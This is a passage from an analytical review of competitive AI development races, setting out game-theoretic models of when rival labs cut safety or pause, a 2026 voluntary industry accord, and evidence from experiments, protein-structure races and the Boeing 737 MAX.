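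The model also ends when one team wins. This suits a race for a decisive strategic advantage, but not the competition for customers, where a new AI model has taken the lead every few weeks. So the model best fits the reward with the least evidence behind it. Roussel and colleagues, whose model also stops at the first success, point out that the loser might still build its system, which would add to the danger.

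Each team chooses once, at the same time as its rivals. Fudenberg and Koh contrast such models with races in which companies can see and respond to what the others do, which gives them ways to restrain one another. Armstrong and colleagues mention that their model could be refined by having the process unfold over time, making knowledge of capabilities uncertain, and letting enmity differ between teams.

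The result also depends on teams being able to choose any safety level from 0 to 1. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states can only pause or race, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of disaster. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with moderate uncertainty, their formulas imply that both states race if a disaster is less than about 0.8 times as bad as winning is good, and both pause if it is more than about 2.2 times as bad. Between those values, the states are in an assurance game.

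Roussel and colleagues attribute this partly to letting a disaster be much worse than losing. But Armstrong and colleagues' enmity scale already allows for that. In a winner-takes-all race, a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good is equivalent to an enmity of 0.1. The all-or-nothing choice seems to make the difference, because Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck but keep safety on a sliding scale, and still find only one equilibrium when capabilities are public. Many real precautions, such as delaying a release, are closer to all-or-nothing. For those, what developers expect of one another may matter more than it does in the original model.

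### Danger from the losers, and teams that differ

In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's precautions affect the danger. Each team then has less reason to be careful, because its own precautions only partly determine the risk of disaster. In the original model, two teams with no information, e = 1, µ = 2 and no luck are completely safe. If both teams' precautions count equally, Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula gives a safety level of 0.5, so the risk rises from 0 to 50 percent.

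This change may matter less if losers hold back. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of states competing for risky technologies, finds that a lagging state waits to catch up with the leader before using the technology if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state isn't very capable.

Gan's model also lets a disaster come from any lab. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues' model, it treats speed itself as a danger, because a lab that trains stronger models quickly has less time to learn how to control them. In Gan's illustrative scenario, racing labs spend 5 percent of their computing power on safety and face a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Making every lab spend 25 percent on safety lowers the risk to 53.6 percent, while a common rule on the pace of research lowers it to 4.1 percent. These numbers depend on assumed inputs, including the 75 percent. But if speed is a large part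 of the danger, a model in which teams choose only their precautions will miss much of a race's effect on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also give every team the same enmity. If there were two teams with different enmities and public information, the leader's safety would depend on when the follower would find it worthwhile to overtake, so the e in ∆ ÷ e would be the follower's enmity. A leader with no enmity would still have to cut safety if its follower badly wanted to win, because otherwise the follower would win with even fewer precautions.

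Teams may also disagree about how bad or how likely a disaster would be. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects working on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Several of the projects were run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when one side cares less about a disaster, the other side also becomes less careful in response.

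Suppose two teams don't know their capabilities, µ is 2, and one team thinks a disaster is impossible and takes no precautions. If the other takes full precautions, the careless team wins seven times out of eight. The careful team does best by lowering its safety to two thirds of the maximum, but it still wins only about 22 percent of the time. The overall risk of disaster is then 85 percent, compared with zero if both teams were careful.

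## When rivals who share the danger keep racing and when they stop

The heads of two frontier developers have said they would welcome a slowdown if everyone else slowed down too. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. In a different session he suggested a "slightly slower pace", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied, "I would prefer that." Neither thought he could slow down alone. Hassabis said a pause would need international collaboration, and Amodei said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

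*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Amodei's reply as if it were about the pause, but he was agreeing to less. Staff at the AI companies have been cautious too. Fortune (2026) reported that many of them signed a joint statement in July asking Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, but they did not ask any company to slow down at the moment.

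These statements would fit a prisoner's dilemma as well as an assurance game, so we can't tell from them whether any developer would stop. Fudenberg and Koh address that question in two papers by modelling firms that watch each other and respond.

### A race that stops too late

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that improve their technology at the same steady speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that has stopped can't start again. A firm's profit rises as its own technology improves and falls as its rival's improves. Improving the most advanced technology risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they can keep selling what they have built.

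A firm deciding whether to continue for another month compares the percentage by which the month's progress would raise its future profit with the hazard, the chance that disaster strikes that month. If progress would raise all its future profit by 3 percent, and there is a 1 percent chance of losing all of it, the firm does better to continue. Fudenberg and Koh show that if two firms can see each other stop, neither continues past the point where the hazard equals this gain.

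Suppose a month of progress raises a firm's own profit by 3 percent and lowers its rival's by 2.5 percent, and the monthly hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.1 percentage points each month. When both firms continue, each gains only about 0.5 percent a month, because its rival's progress cancels most of its own gain. The best time for both to stop is month 5, when the hazard reaches 0.5 percent. But each firm gains 3 percent from its own progress, so both continue until month 30, when the hazard reaches 3 percent.

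This is what each firm gets if both stop in a given month, with profit at the start equal to 100.

| Month when both stop | Monthly hazard by then | Chance of disaster along the way | Profit without a disaster | Average profit, counting a disaster as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.2% | 102.5 | 101.3 |
| 15 | 1.5% | 10.6% | 107.8 | 96.3 |
| 30 | 3% | 36% | 116.2 | 74.1 |

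By racing to month 30, the firms end up with about a quarter less on average than if they had never started.

Neither firm stops sooner because it would lose by stopping alone. If one stopped at month 15, for example, it would give up its 3 percent a month, and its rival would see this and still continue to month 30. The firm that stopped would face the same danger as before while its profit shrank by 2.5 percent a month. So from month 5 to month 30 the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma.

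After month 30 the firms would be in an assurance game. Each would prefer to stop if its rival stopped too, but would keep racing if it was sure its rival would never stop, because stopping alone would not remove the danger. They avoid this problem by stopping at month 30, since each can see what the other does and knows that if it stops, the other will follow.

Transformer describes the executives at Davos as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. If that is right, more trust between them won't help much, and they need a rule with penalties. If the danger is already high enough to put them in an assurance game, where each would rather stop if the others do, they mainly need to believe that the others will stop and be able to see that they have.

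In this example, a firm would stop at month 30 even if its rival never got past the start, because its own gain would still be 3 percent a month. The example therefore does not show that having a rival makes a firm go further. Taking the risk would raise that firm's average profit by about 57 percent. When two rivals both take it, each ends up worse off, because most of what each gains is taken from the other.

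In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where each firm's market share depends on how far ahead it is, rivalry does push firms further. With one set of numbers from their charts, two rivals can race until the chance of disaster reaches about 78 percent, while a firm whose rival stayed at the start would stop at about 44 percent. This supports the incentive claim more directly, because the two cases differ only in whether the rival keeps up.

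Both examples assume that the danger ends when the firms stop. If advanced AI stayed dangerous after development stopped, stopping would only prevent the danger from growing. A severe danger that wasn't growing would give firms no reason to stop. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms already facing a lot of danger would have little left to protect, so greater danger could even prolong the race.

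### When a firm can't see or trust its rival

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that when one firm stops, its rival finds out only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped loses ground and is still in danger. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

In the earlier example, though, the delay would have to be extremely long. If the hazard levels off at 4 percent a month after month 30 and the firms discount future profit by 1 percent a month, then by Fudenberg and Koh's formula, never stopping is an equilibrium only if the average delay is more than about 117 months. A firm that survives until its rival notices it has stopped can keep its profits indefinitely, and even a modest chance of this is better than racing until disaster. With shorter delays the firms do eventually stop, but each would like the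 other to stop first, so both may keep racing for a while.

Doubt about whether a rival would ever stop is a bigger problem. Fudenberg and Koh suppose each firm might be "crazy", meaning it never stops, whatever happens. The other firms' choices then depend on trust, the probability a firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop.

When trust is low, no firm stops in any equilibrium. When trust is moderate, willing firms all stop at once in one equilibrium and never stop in another. When trust is high, a firm may stop first and count on its rival to follow, so two willing firms are unlikely to race forever.

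In the example that Fudenberg and Koh chart, a firm doesn't need much trust to stop racing. If we take their unit of time to be a year, progress raises a firm's own profit by 50 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 25 percent, and the chance of disaster in the first year is 63 percent. If firms take two years on average to notice a stop, trust below about 9 percent counts as low and trust above about 17 percent counts as high. At 50 percent trust, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most about 4 percent.

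These thresholds are so low because racing on is close to suicidal in this example. A less dangerous technology would require more trust. But trust doesn't help if a rival really will never stop. If each of the two firms has a 50 percent chance of being such a rival, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one is, and disaster then follows whatever the other does.

Noticing a stop sooner can also keep firms racing. In the charted example, with trust at about 8 percent, both firms stopping at once is an equilibrium if they take more than about 28 months on average to notice a stop. If they take between 7 and 28 months, it isn't, because each firm would rather race on until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Below about 7 months, the rival would respond quickly enough for a firm to risk stopping first.

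### Slowing down so that safety can catch up

Firms in *Racing to Ruin* can only stop for good, while those in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' full speed, and disaster can happen only while the leading firm's AI is more advanced than safety research can handle. Firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research, which carries no risk.

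We can use the same profit numbers as before and suppose that safety research advances half as fast as the firms do at full speed, and that the hazard is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. There are then three possibilities.

| Monthly hazard when AI is ahead of safety | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25% | Racing only |
| 0.25% to 1.5% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1.5% | Pacing only |

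The lower boundary comes from what the firms gain together. Each firm's profit grows by 0.5 percent a month if both race and by 0.25 percent if both pace themselves, so a hazard below the 0.25-point difference doesn't justify slowing down. The upper boundary comes from what one firm gains alone, which is half of 3 percent, or 1.5 percent. Above that, a firm in the lead would prefer to stay at the safe pace for a while even if it knew its rival would keep racing.

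This is more hopeful than *Racing to Ruin*, where the firms kept racing long after both would have gained by stopping. Here the firms can sustain pacing as soon as it is better for both. A firm that slows down can speed up again, so a rival that breaks away can expect it to stop holding back. But between the two boundaries, pacing is not guaranteed. Two firms could be stuck in a race that both regret and that neither could end by slowing down alone.

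Faster safety research makes pacing more likely. If it advanced at 80 percent of the firms' full speed, the boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.6 percent. But Fudenberg and Koh also find that if the hazard rises steadily as AI gets further ahead of safety, racing can remain stable even when safety research is almost as fast as the firms.

Whether firms pause also depends on how far AI is already ahead of safety research. With a hazard of 1 percent a month and future profit discounted at 1 percent a month, two evenly matched firms would pause if safety research could catch up within about 80 months. If it would take longer, they would keep racing, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth and being exposed to danger for too long. So "pacing only" doesn't mean that firms slow down from every starting point.

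The firms in this model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

AI companies often have in-house models more advanced than any they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it, during which rivals can't see it. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before rivals respond, and it keeps the lead afterwards.

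Secrecy does the most harm when the danger is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.3 percent a month, their formula implies that pacing breaks down if models stay hidden for more than about five months. If the hazard is 1 percent a month, that limit rises to about 89 months.

One remedy Fudenberg and Koh suggest is an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation that follows a company's internal research. This would shorten or end the hidden period and make pacing possible in more cases, but racing would often still be an equilibrium as well.

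### How much difference a common rule could make

The firms and profits in these examples are invented. Gan tries to estimate how much competition would matter in a more detailed scenario with three labs. The scenario begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every scientific field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable, and keeps to that share throughout.

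Racing labs use half their computing power this way and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the share that is best for the labs as a group, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 6 percent. The 4.1 percent mentioned earlier is for a rule that also raises every lab's spending on safety.

This common rule is close to a ban, since it allows labs to spend only 0.06 percent of their computing power on capability research. They still finish within six years because Gan assumes that their total computing power doubles every six months, which makes it about 2,900 times larger by month 69. If the rule could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the lowest chance of catastrophe it could achieve is 47 percent.

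Gan identifies two reasons why three labs race faster than a common rule would allow. First, they compete for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it finishes early. Second, a catastrophe started by any lab would ruin all three, but each lab counts only its own third of the loss that its speed makes more likely.

If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if labs start counting the whole loss first, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the last 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to everything it gains from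 speed, including the prize.

In this scenario, the first-mover incentive does a lot of damage, but mainly because labs also ignore most of the harm to their rivals. It does less damage when the technology is less dangerous. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe for racing labs, the incentive accounts for 69 percent of the damage if Gan removes it first, 20 percent if Gan removes it second, and 44 percent on average.

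The inputs to Gan's model are judgements about a scenario, not estimates from data. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes the share of computing power that racing labs use. Gan then calculates how strong the contest would have to be for labs to choose that share. The model therefore shows how much coming first would have to matter for labs to race this hard, but it can't show that real labs do.

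With some plausible inputs, no contest, however weak, would make labs choose to spend exactly half their computing power on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, their other reasons for speed would already push them above half. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates aren't conditional on AI advancing at full speed through this period, so a higher number is reasonable for the model, but nobody knows how much higher. The results also assume that safety research makes AI safer when it has more time. If the research produced nothing, going slower would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down.

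### Restraint by one lab

Gan calculates what happens if one of three labs slows down voluntarily and its two rivals adjust. If no lab holds back, each spends 50 percent of its computing power on capability research and the risk is 75 percent.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Risk if only one lab holds back | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
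| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even a lab that nearly gives up capability research on its own achieves only 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to every lab. Its rivals slow down a little, partly because they face one fewer serious competitor, but they still compete with each other.

Gan's model may underestimate what one lab could do, because each lab chooses a single research share for the whole period and so can't stop partway through and persuade its rivals to follow. In *Racing to Ruin*, the race ends when one lab does this. But it only works if the rivals can see that the lab has stopped, expect it to stick to that decision, and think the danger is high enough that they would rather stop than take the lead. If they think the danger is low, they will treat the lab's restraint as a chance to get ahead.

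A developer or state may also have its own reasons to wait. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study a race in which waiting lets states learn more about a risky technology before they use it. Some restraint can therefore benefit whoever shows it, even if no rival does the same.

A common rule would have to cover newcomers as well, because one that bound only today's leaders could lose much of its effect if other labs caught up. In Gan's main version of the model, labs put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research when two are racing, 50 percent when three are, and 95 percent, the most the model allows, when four are. This fits Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding that competitors put more of their effort into speed when there are more of them.

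### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models, a team that checks whether the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI.

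Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. The accord could lower the risk by making labs do more for safety, but the labs would cancel some of this benefit by going faster. For example, if safety research became 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if labs kept their old speed. But racing labs would raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, leaving the risk at 66 percent.

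The conclusion about speed is convincing and doesn't depend on Gan's scenario numbers. If an agreement lets each company choose its own speed, each company still has its reason to hurry. Making the same four requirements law would not change this.

However, Gan's model leaves out one way the accord might help. Outside auditors who see unreleased models could reveal that a company is secretly speeding up, the problem that hidden capabilities cause in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. But according to Gan, the accord does not require companies to publish the auditors' findings, so a rival deciding whether to slow down might learn nothing from them.

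### Three kinds of information

This suggests that openness makes a race safer. The earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that teams take more risks when they know more, but the two results are about different kinds of information.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing a rival's capability can show a team that a small cut in safety would win the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues study the same kind of knowledge in a model that adds luck. In both models, teams make their choices at the same time and can't revise them, so a team can't make its rival more careful by being careful itself.

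In Fudenberg and Koh's papers, the information that matters is whether a rival has stopped or sped up. A firm that can see its rival stop can safely stop too, and a firm that knows its rival would notice has less to gain from secretly speeding up. Such information usually helps, except when trust is so low that quicker news only encourages firms to wait for confirmation.

**Sharing research findings.** Gan considers an ideal case in which every lab immediately publishes all its findings about making AI more capable, so rivals can copy a breakthrough rather than just learn that it happened. No lab can then get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each lab's research also moves all the labs forward together, so a lab that speeds up no longer gains time for itself while leaving most of the added danger to others. In the model, the labs slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without the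 rule.

Labs fall far short of this ideal, publishing late and keeping some findings to themselves. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the findings without publishing their own. Companies seem to be becoming more secretive, too. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reports that they now keep private some research they might once have shared. The ideal case also assumes that every developer cares about the danger, and publishing everything would help any that doesn't.

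An evaluator can reassure a company's rivals by reporting that the company has kept to an agreed pace, but it may be hard to do this without also revealing how capable the company's best unreleased model is. The rivals would then learn how small a shortcut would put them in front. The evaluator could avoid some of this by reporting only whether the company has stayed within the limit. That would work best with a common rule, which would give the evaluator an agreed limit to check.

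## Evidence from experiments and from races in other fields

The models above assume that developers understand their incentives and act on them, but real people might take more or less care than would maximize their payoffs. Researchers can't randomly assign close rivals to AI developers, so the evidence comes from laboratory games with small stakes and from other fields where the stakes are real but the rivals weren't randomly assigned.

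### An AI race in the laboratory

The study closest to the subject is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online to play companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, two paired players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. A player who chose Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each.

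The winner risked a setback that could wipe out everything they had earned. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. Tied players faced the same risk, but losers faced none.

Even when the maximum chance of a setback is 90 percent, taking some risk can raise a player's average score. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe ties and gets 59 points, while one who plays Unsafe once wins the race and averages about 99 points, even with a 10 percent chance of a setback.

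Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions that people would play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people who chose riskier gambles in a separate task would play Unsafe more often. But the frequency of Unsafe play was almost identical at the two risk levels, and choices in the gambling task did not predict how often people played Unsafe.

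The researchers added the 10 percent version after seeing the first results, and unsafe play was somewhat more common in it than in the other two versions. (One caption in the paper reverses this, but the test statistics and regression estimates both show more unsafe play in the 10 percent version.) So people responded to the size of the danger, but only when the difference was large.

### Copying the rival, and falling behind

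After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Exploratory searches like this can turn up coincidences, so the results need confirmation from new data.

The clearest pattern was that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the two fullest versions of the analysis, the coefficients for the rival's last move were 0.64 and 0.61. With an effect of that size, if a participant who had just played Safe had a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe next when the rival had also played Safe, the chance would be about 65 percent when the rival had played Unsafe.

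This association is strong in all the main regressions but weaker in the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more inclined to play Unsafe than others. The coefficient there is 0.28 and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from chance pairings of two players who were both already inclined to play Unsafe.

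The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the effect was significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again than those who were behind. Averaged over all situations, being ahead or behind made no clear difference.

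The rules also give trailing players a reason other than fear to play Unsafe. Losers never suffer a setback, so a player too far behind to catch up can collect the extra 1.4 points every round at no risk. In a real race, a company in last place could still cause a disaster.

The study's main limitation is that every player had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the danger but not the competition, so their results show how people behave in a race, but not whether racing makes them less careful than they would be alone. Copying the other player's last move is also common in other kinds of repeated games. Players who took risks endangered only their own winnings, whereas in most of the models above a disaster ruins everyone. We can't tell from this game whether sharing the risk would make people more careful, because they could also hurt the other player, or less careful, because playing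 Safe would no longer keep them out of danger.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play this game against one another and extended it to groups of three, four and five. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the co-authors.

Before interpreting any moves, the team checked whether the models could follow the game, using 41 test items on topics including the rules, the current positions and the expected payoffs. A model could answer questions about the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate its payoffs. Giving a model the correct arithmetic or changing the required answer format could change its later moves, even though the game stayed the same.

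Models that played Unsafe about equally often could react very differently to a rival's last move or to being behind. Adding players did not steadily raise or lower the rate of Unsafe play. This doesn't contradict the theoretical models in which more competitors mean more danger, because Pham and colleagues describe their multiplayer results as exploratory and do not claim to have isolated the effect of an extra player.

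These results are very weak evidence about people, and Pham and colleagues say they do not treat the models as substitutes for human participants. A language model has no money at stake, and a considered choice shouldn't change when only the wording of the game does. The results could matter for companies that let AI agents make decisions in competitive settings, but only for the models and prompts the team tested.

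The checks raise a doubt about the human experiment. Participants had to pass a comprehension test within five attempts, but they could have understood the game's rules without being able to work out its odds. That may be one reason they behaved the same at 60 and 90 percent.

### Contests, patent races and role play

Economists have run contest experiments for decades, mostly with money rather than safety at stake. According to Fernández Domingos and Han's summary, people often take bigger gambles when gambling improves their rank, when they are otherwise unlikely to win, and when the winner takes most of the prize. The effect also depends on the contest's details, gender, and whether someone has won or lost before.

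Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking Tournaments*, show that the best choice in their two-person contest depends partly on whether the players' gambles succeed and fail together. If they do, a leader can protect its lead by taking the same gamble as its rival. If the gambles are independent, the leader may do better to play safe while the rival gambles. Participants in their experiment mostly behaved as this reasoning predicts.

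Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, found that professional weightlifters' risk-taking also depended on their rank. Weightlifters have to announce the weight they will attempt before they lift it. Those just behind the leaders took the most risk, while those far down the ranking took less, so being further behind did not always mean taking more risk.

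Patent race experiments instead measure how much people spend on getting ahead. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested an influential theory of such races and found little support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close, and a widening gap did not turn the contest into a monopoly. Tied players invested more near the finish, but players in general invested more as they progressed, so being tied may not have been the reason.

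In a newer experiment, Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found that tied players tried hardest, leaders less hard, and followers least. This is consistent with players gambling when they are behind. A follower who expects to lose has a reason to save effort, which is spent whether or not it leads to a win, and a reason to gamble, because a bad outcome would leave them little worse off. A developer that fell well behind might then work less hard and also take more risks, but this is only a plausible guess, because neither patent race experiment measured precautions.

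Role-playing games resemble the real decisions more closely. In *Intelligence Rising*, participants act as the leaders of governments and AI companies while a facilitator describes how the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 of these games over four years. It reports that races between the teams were destabilising, and that teams often reached international agreements but found it hard to keep them robust.

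These are the organisers' impressions, and no comparison group played without rivals. The designers also set the rules, including how dangerous haste is, and people who sign up for a game about AI futures may expect a race. The games are good for discovering moves that a payoff table leaves out, such as stealing a rival's work, but they are poor evidence of how often competition leads to carelessness.

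### The race to publish protein structures

The best evidence from real careers comes from structural biology, in which scientists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets more of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 newly solved structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The archive includes objective quality measures for each structure, such as how detailed the X-ray data are and how well the proposed structure fits them. Hill and Stein could therefore measure the quality of a team's work separately from the importance of the protein.

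A project counted as a race if two teams had worked on the same or nearly the same protein, and the losing team had already submitted its structure when the winner's became public. About 8 percent of structures from ordinary laboratories were in such races. But scientists keep their projects secret, so someone may rush because she wrongly believes she has a rival, or take her time because she doesn't know about a real one.

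Hill and Stein therefore looked at what attracts rivals. They predicted how often other papers would cite each protein structure from facts scientists knew beforehand, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers had already discussed it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th.

The important proteins were about 60 percent more likely to be in a race. Teams finished them about two and a half months faster, but the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, that is a drop from the middle to about the 24th percentile. The pattern also appears among projects led by the same scientist, so careless scientists choosing important proteins doesn't fully explain it.

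### Scientists with less reason to race

Important proteins could be harder to solve. When Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, which predicts difficulty fairly well, the estimate fell by only about a tenth. Their better check uses structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose task was to map as many different kinds of protein as possible. These groups published papers on about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four fifths for other scientists, so they had less to lose by coming second.

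On unimportant proteins, the two groups did work of similar quality. As importance rose, quality fell much faster in the ordinary laboratories. Hill and Stein attribute the extra decline of 0.4 standard deviations to competition, which also shortened the work by more than four months.

The structural-genomics groups' work was also somewhat worse on important proteins. If that is because these proteins are harder in ways nobody measured, 0.4 is the right estimate. If the groups also cared a little about coming first, the true effect is larger. The comparison could still be misleading if difficulty affected the two kinds of groups differently. This is possible because the structural-genomics groups had larger teams and usually worked on simpler proteins.

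One of Hill and Stein's results fits less well. Teams whose structures had actually been in a race finished about five months faster than teams whose structures had not, but the quality was practically the same. Hill and Stein explain that actual races are a noisy measure of the competition scientists expected, and noise makes an effect look smaller than it is. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why noise would hide an effect on quality and not the effect on speed.

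Hill and Stein tried to get around the noise by comparing human proteins with those of other species, which attract less competition. A human protein is 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and they estimate that this much extra competition lowers quality by about 0.2 standard deviations. The method works only if nothing else about human proteins lowers quality. They found that human proteins are, if anything, slightly less complex, so complexity is unlikely to explain the lower quality, but they can't rule out every other difference.

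### Telling scientists that they have a rival

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine having promising early results. They told some, chosen at random, that another team was very probably working on a similar project, and told the others that this was very unlikely. The project was otherwise the same, so this is close to the comparison needed to test the incentive claim.

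Scientists without a likely rival said they would take 17 months to finish, and those with one said 11. Those with a rival also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4 percent lower on an index of six precautions. The drop was between 5 and 10 percent for the more demanding precautions, repeating the main experiment and running additional experiments. In a larger survey of 8,237 researchers across several sciences, the estimated effect of having a rival on quality was negative in 10 of 11 groups and statistically significant in 9.

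These answers are only what people said they would do, and only about one in ten of those contacted replied. People may also be reluctant to admit they would skip a check, so the true effect could be larger. Even so, the time changed much more than the checks did. Most of these scientists thought they could hurry without giving up the listed precautions, perhaps by putting other work aside.

The reward that produces this behaviour isn't huge. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams who lost a race received 21 percent fewer citations than they would have otherwise and were less likely to publish in a top journal. According to the 2023 version of the study, they were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all. So people can cut corners even when the runner-up still does quite well, if their careers depend on the difference. That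 makes the case more relevant to AI companies, because the winner of their contest also gets a larger share rather than everything.

Other scientists later solved many of the same proteins again, and the best of these versions closed about three quarters of the gap between the rushed structures and what Hill and Stein think the structural-genomics groups would have achieved. But a better structure usually requires a new experiment from scratch. Hill and Stein put the cost of this repeated work at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971, depending on what counts as a repeat and how much each one costs. The first improvement took three years on average. A field can tolerate fixing low-quality protein structures this way, but it would be a bad way to handle mistakes that do irreversible harm.

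Structural biologists once had a custom for avoiding the problem. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually let it work out the structure without competition. This worked like a shared rule without a regulator, but it broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarce. Some journals now try to reduce the advantage of winning by treating a paper that lost a race the same as one that won, which reduces W − L in the earlier formula.

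### The Boeing 737 MAX

A low-quality protein structure rarely endangers anyone, but safety suffered in the competition between Airbus and Boeing. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul airliner with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines, a major Boeing customer, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus. The following month Boeing formally launched the 737 MAX, an update of its 737 that it could deliver years sooner than a new aircraft.

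The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The US House transportation committee (2020) concluded in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* that Boeing was under tremendous financial pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo. According to the committee, this pressure led Boeing to cut costs, hold to its schedule and avoid slowing production. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the expense of simulator training for pilots, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved necessary. This gave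 Boeing a reason to play down MCAS, the plane's new flight-control software. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and he described the result as catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing had kept this from the regulator, airlines and pilots.

Other inquiries emphasized different causes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), by an international panel of regulators, found that Boeing never assessed MCAS as a complete system in the documents it submitted for certification, and that the American regulator did not know enough about MCAS. Indonesia's investigators (2019) listed nine factors in the Lion Air crash, including reliance on one sensor and missing information in the manuals, but also a badly calibrated replacement sensor and poor maintenance records.

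The inquiries provide good evidence that competition with Airbus contributed to Boeing's decisions, but they can't show what Boeing would have done without it. Airlines would prefer cheaper training even if only one company made aircraft, although a monopolist would have less need to please them. Airbus faced the same competition and its new aircraft had no comparable disaster, so competition can't be the whole explanation. People study the 737 MAX because it crashed, and competitive projects that ended well might have been under just as much pressure.

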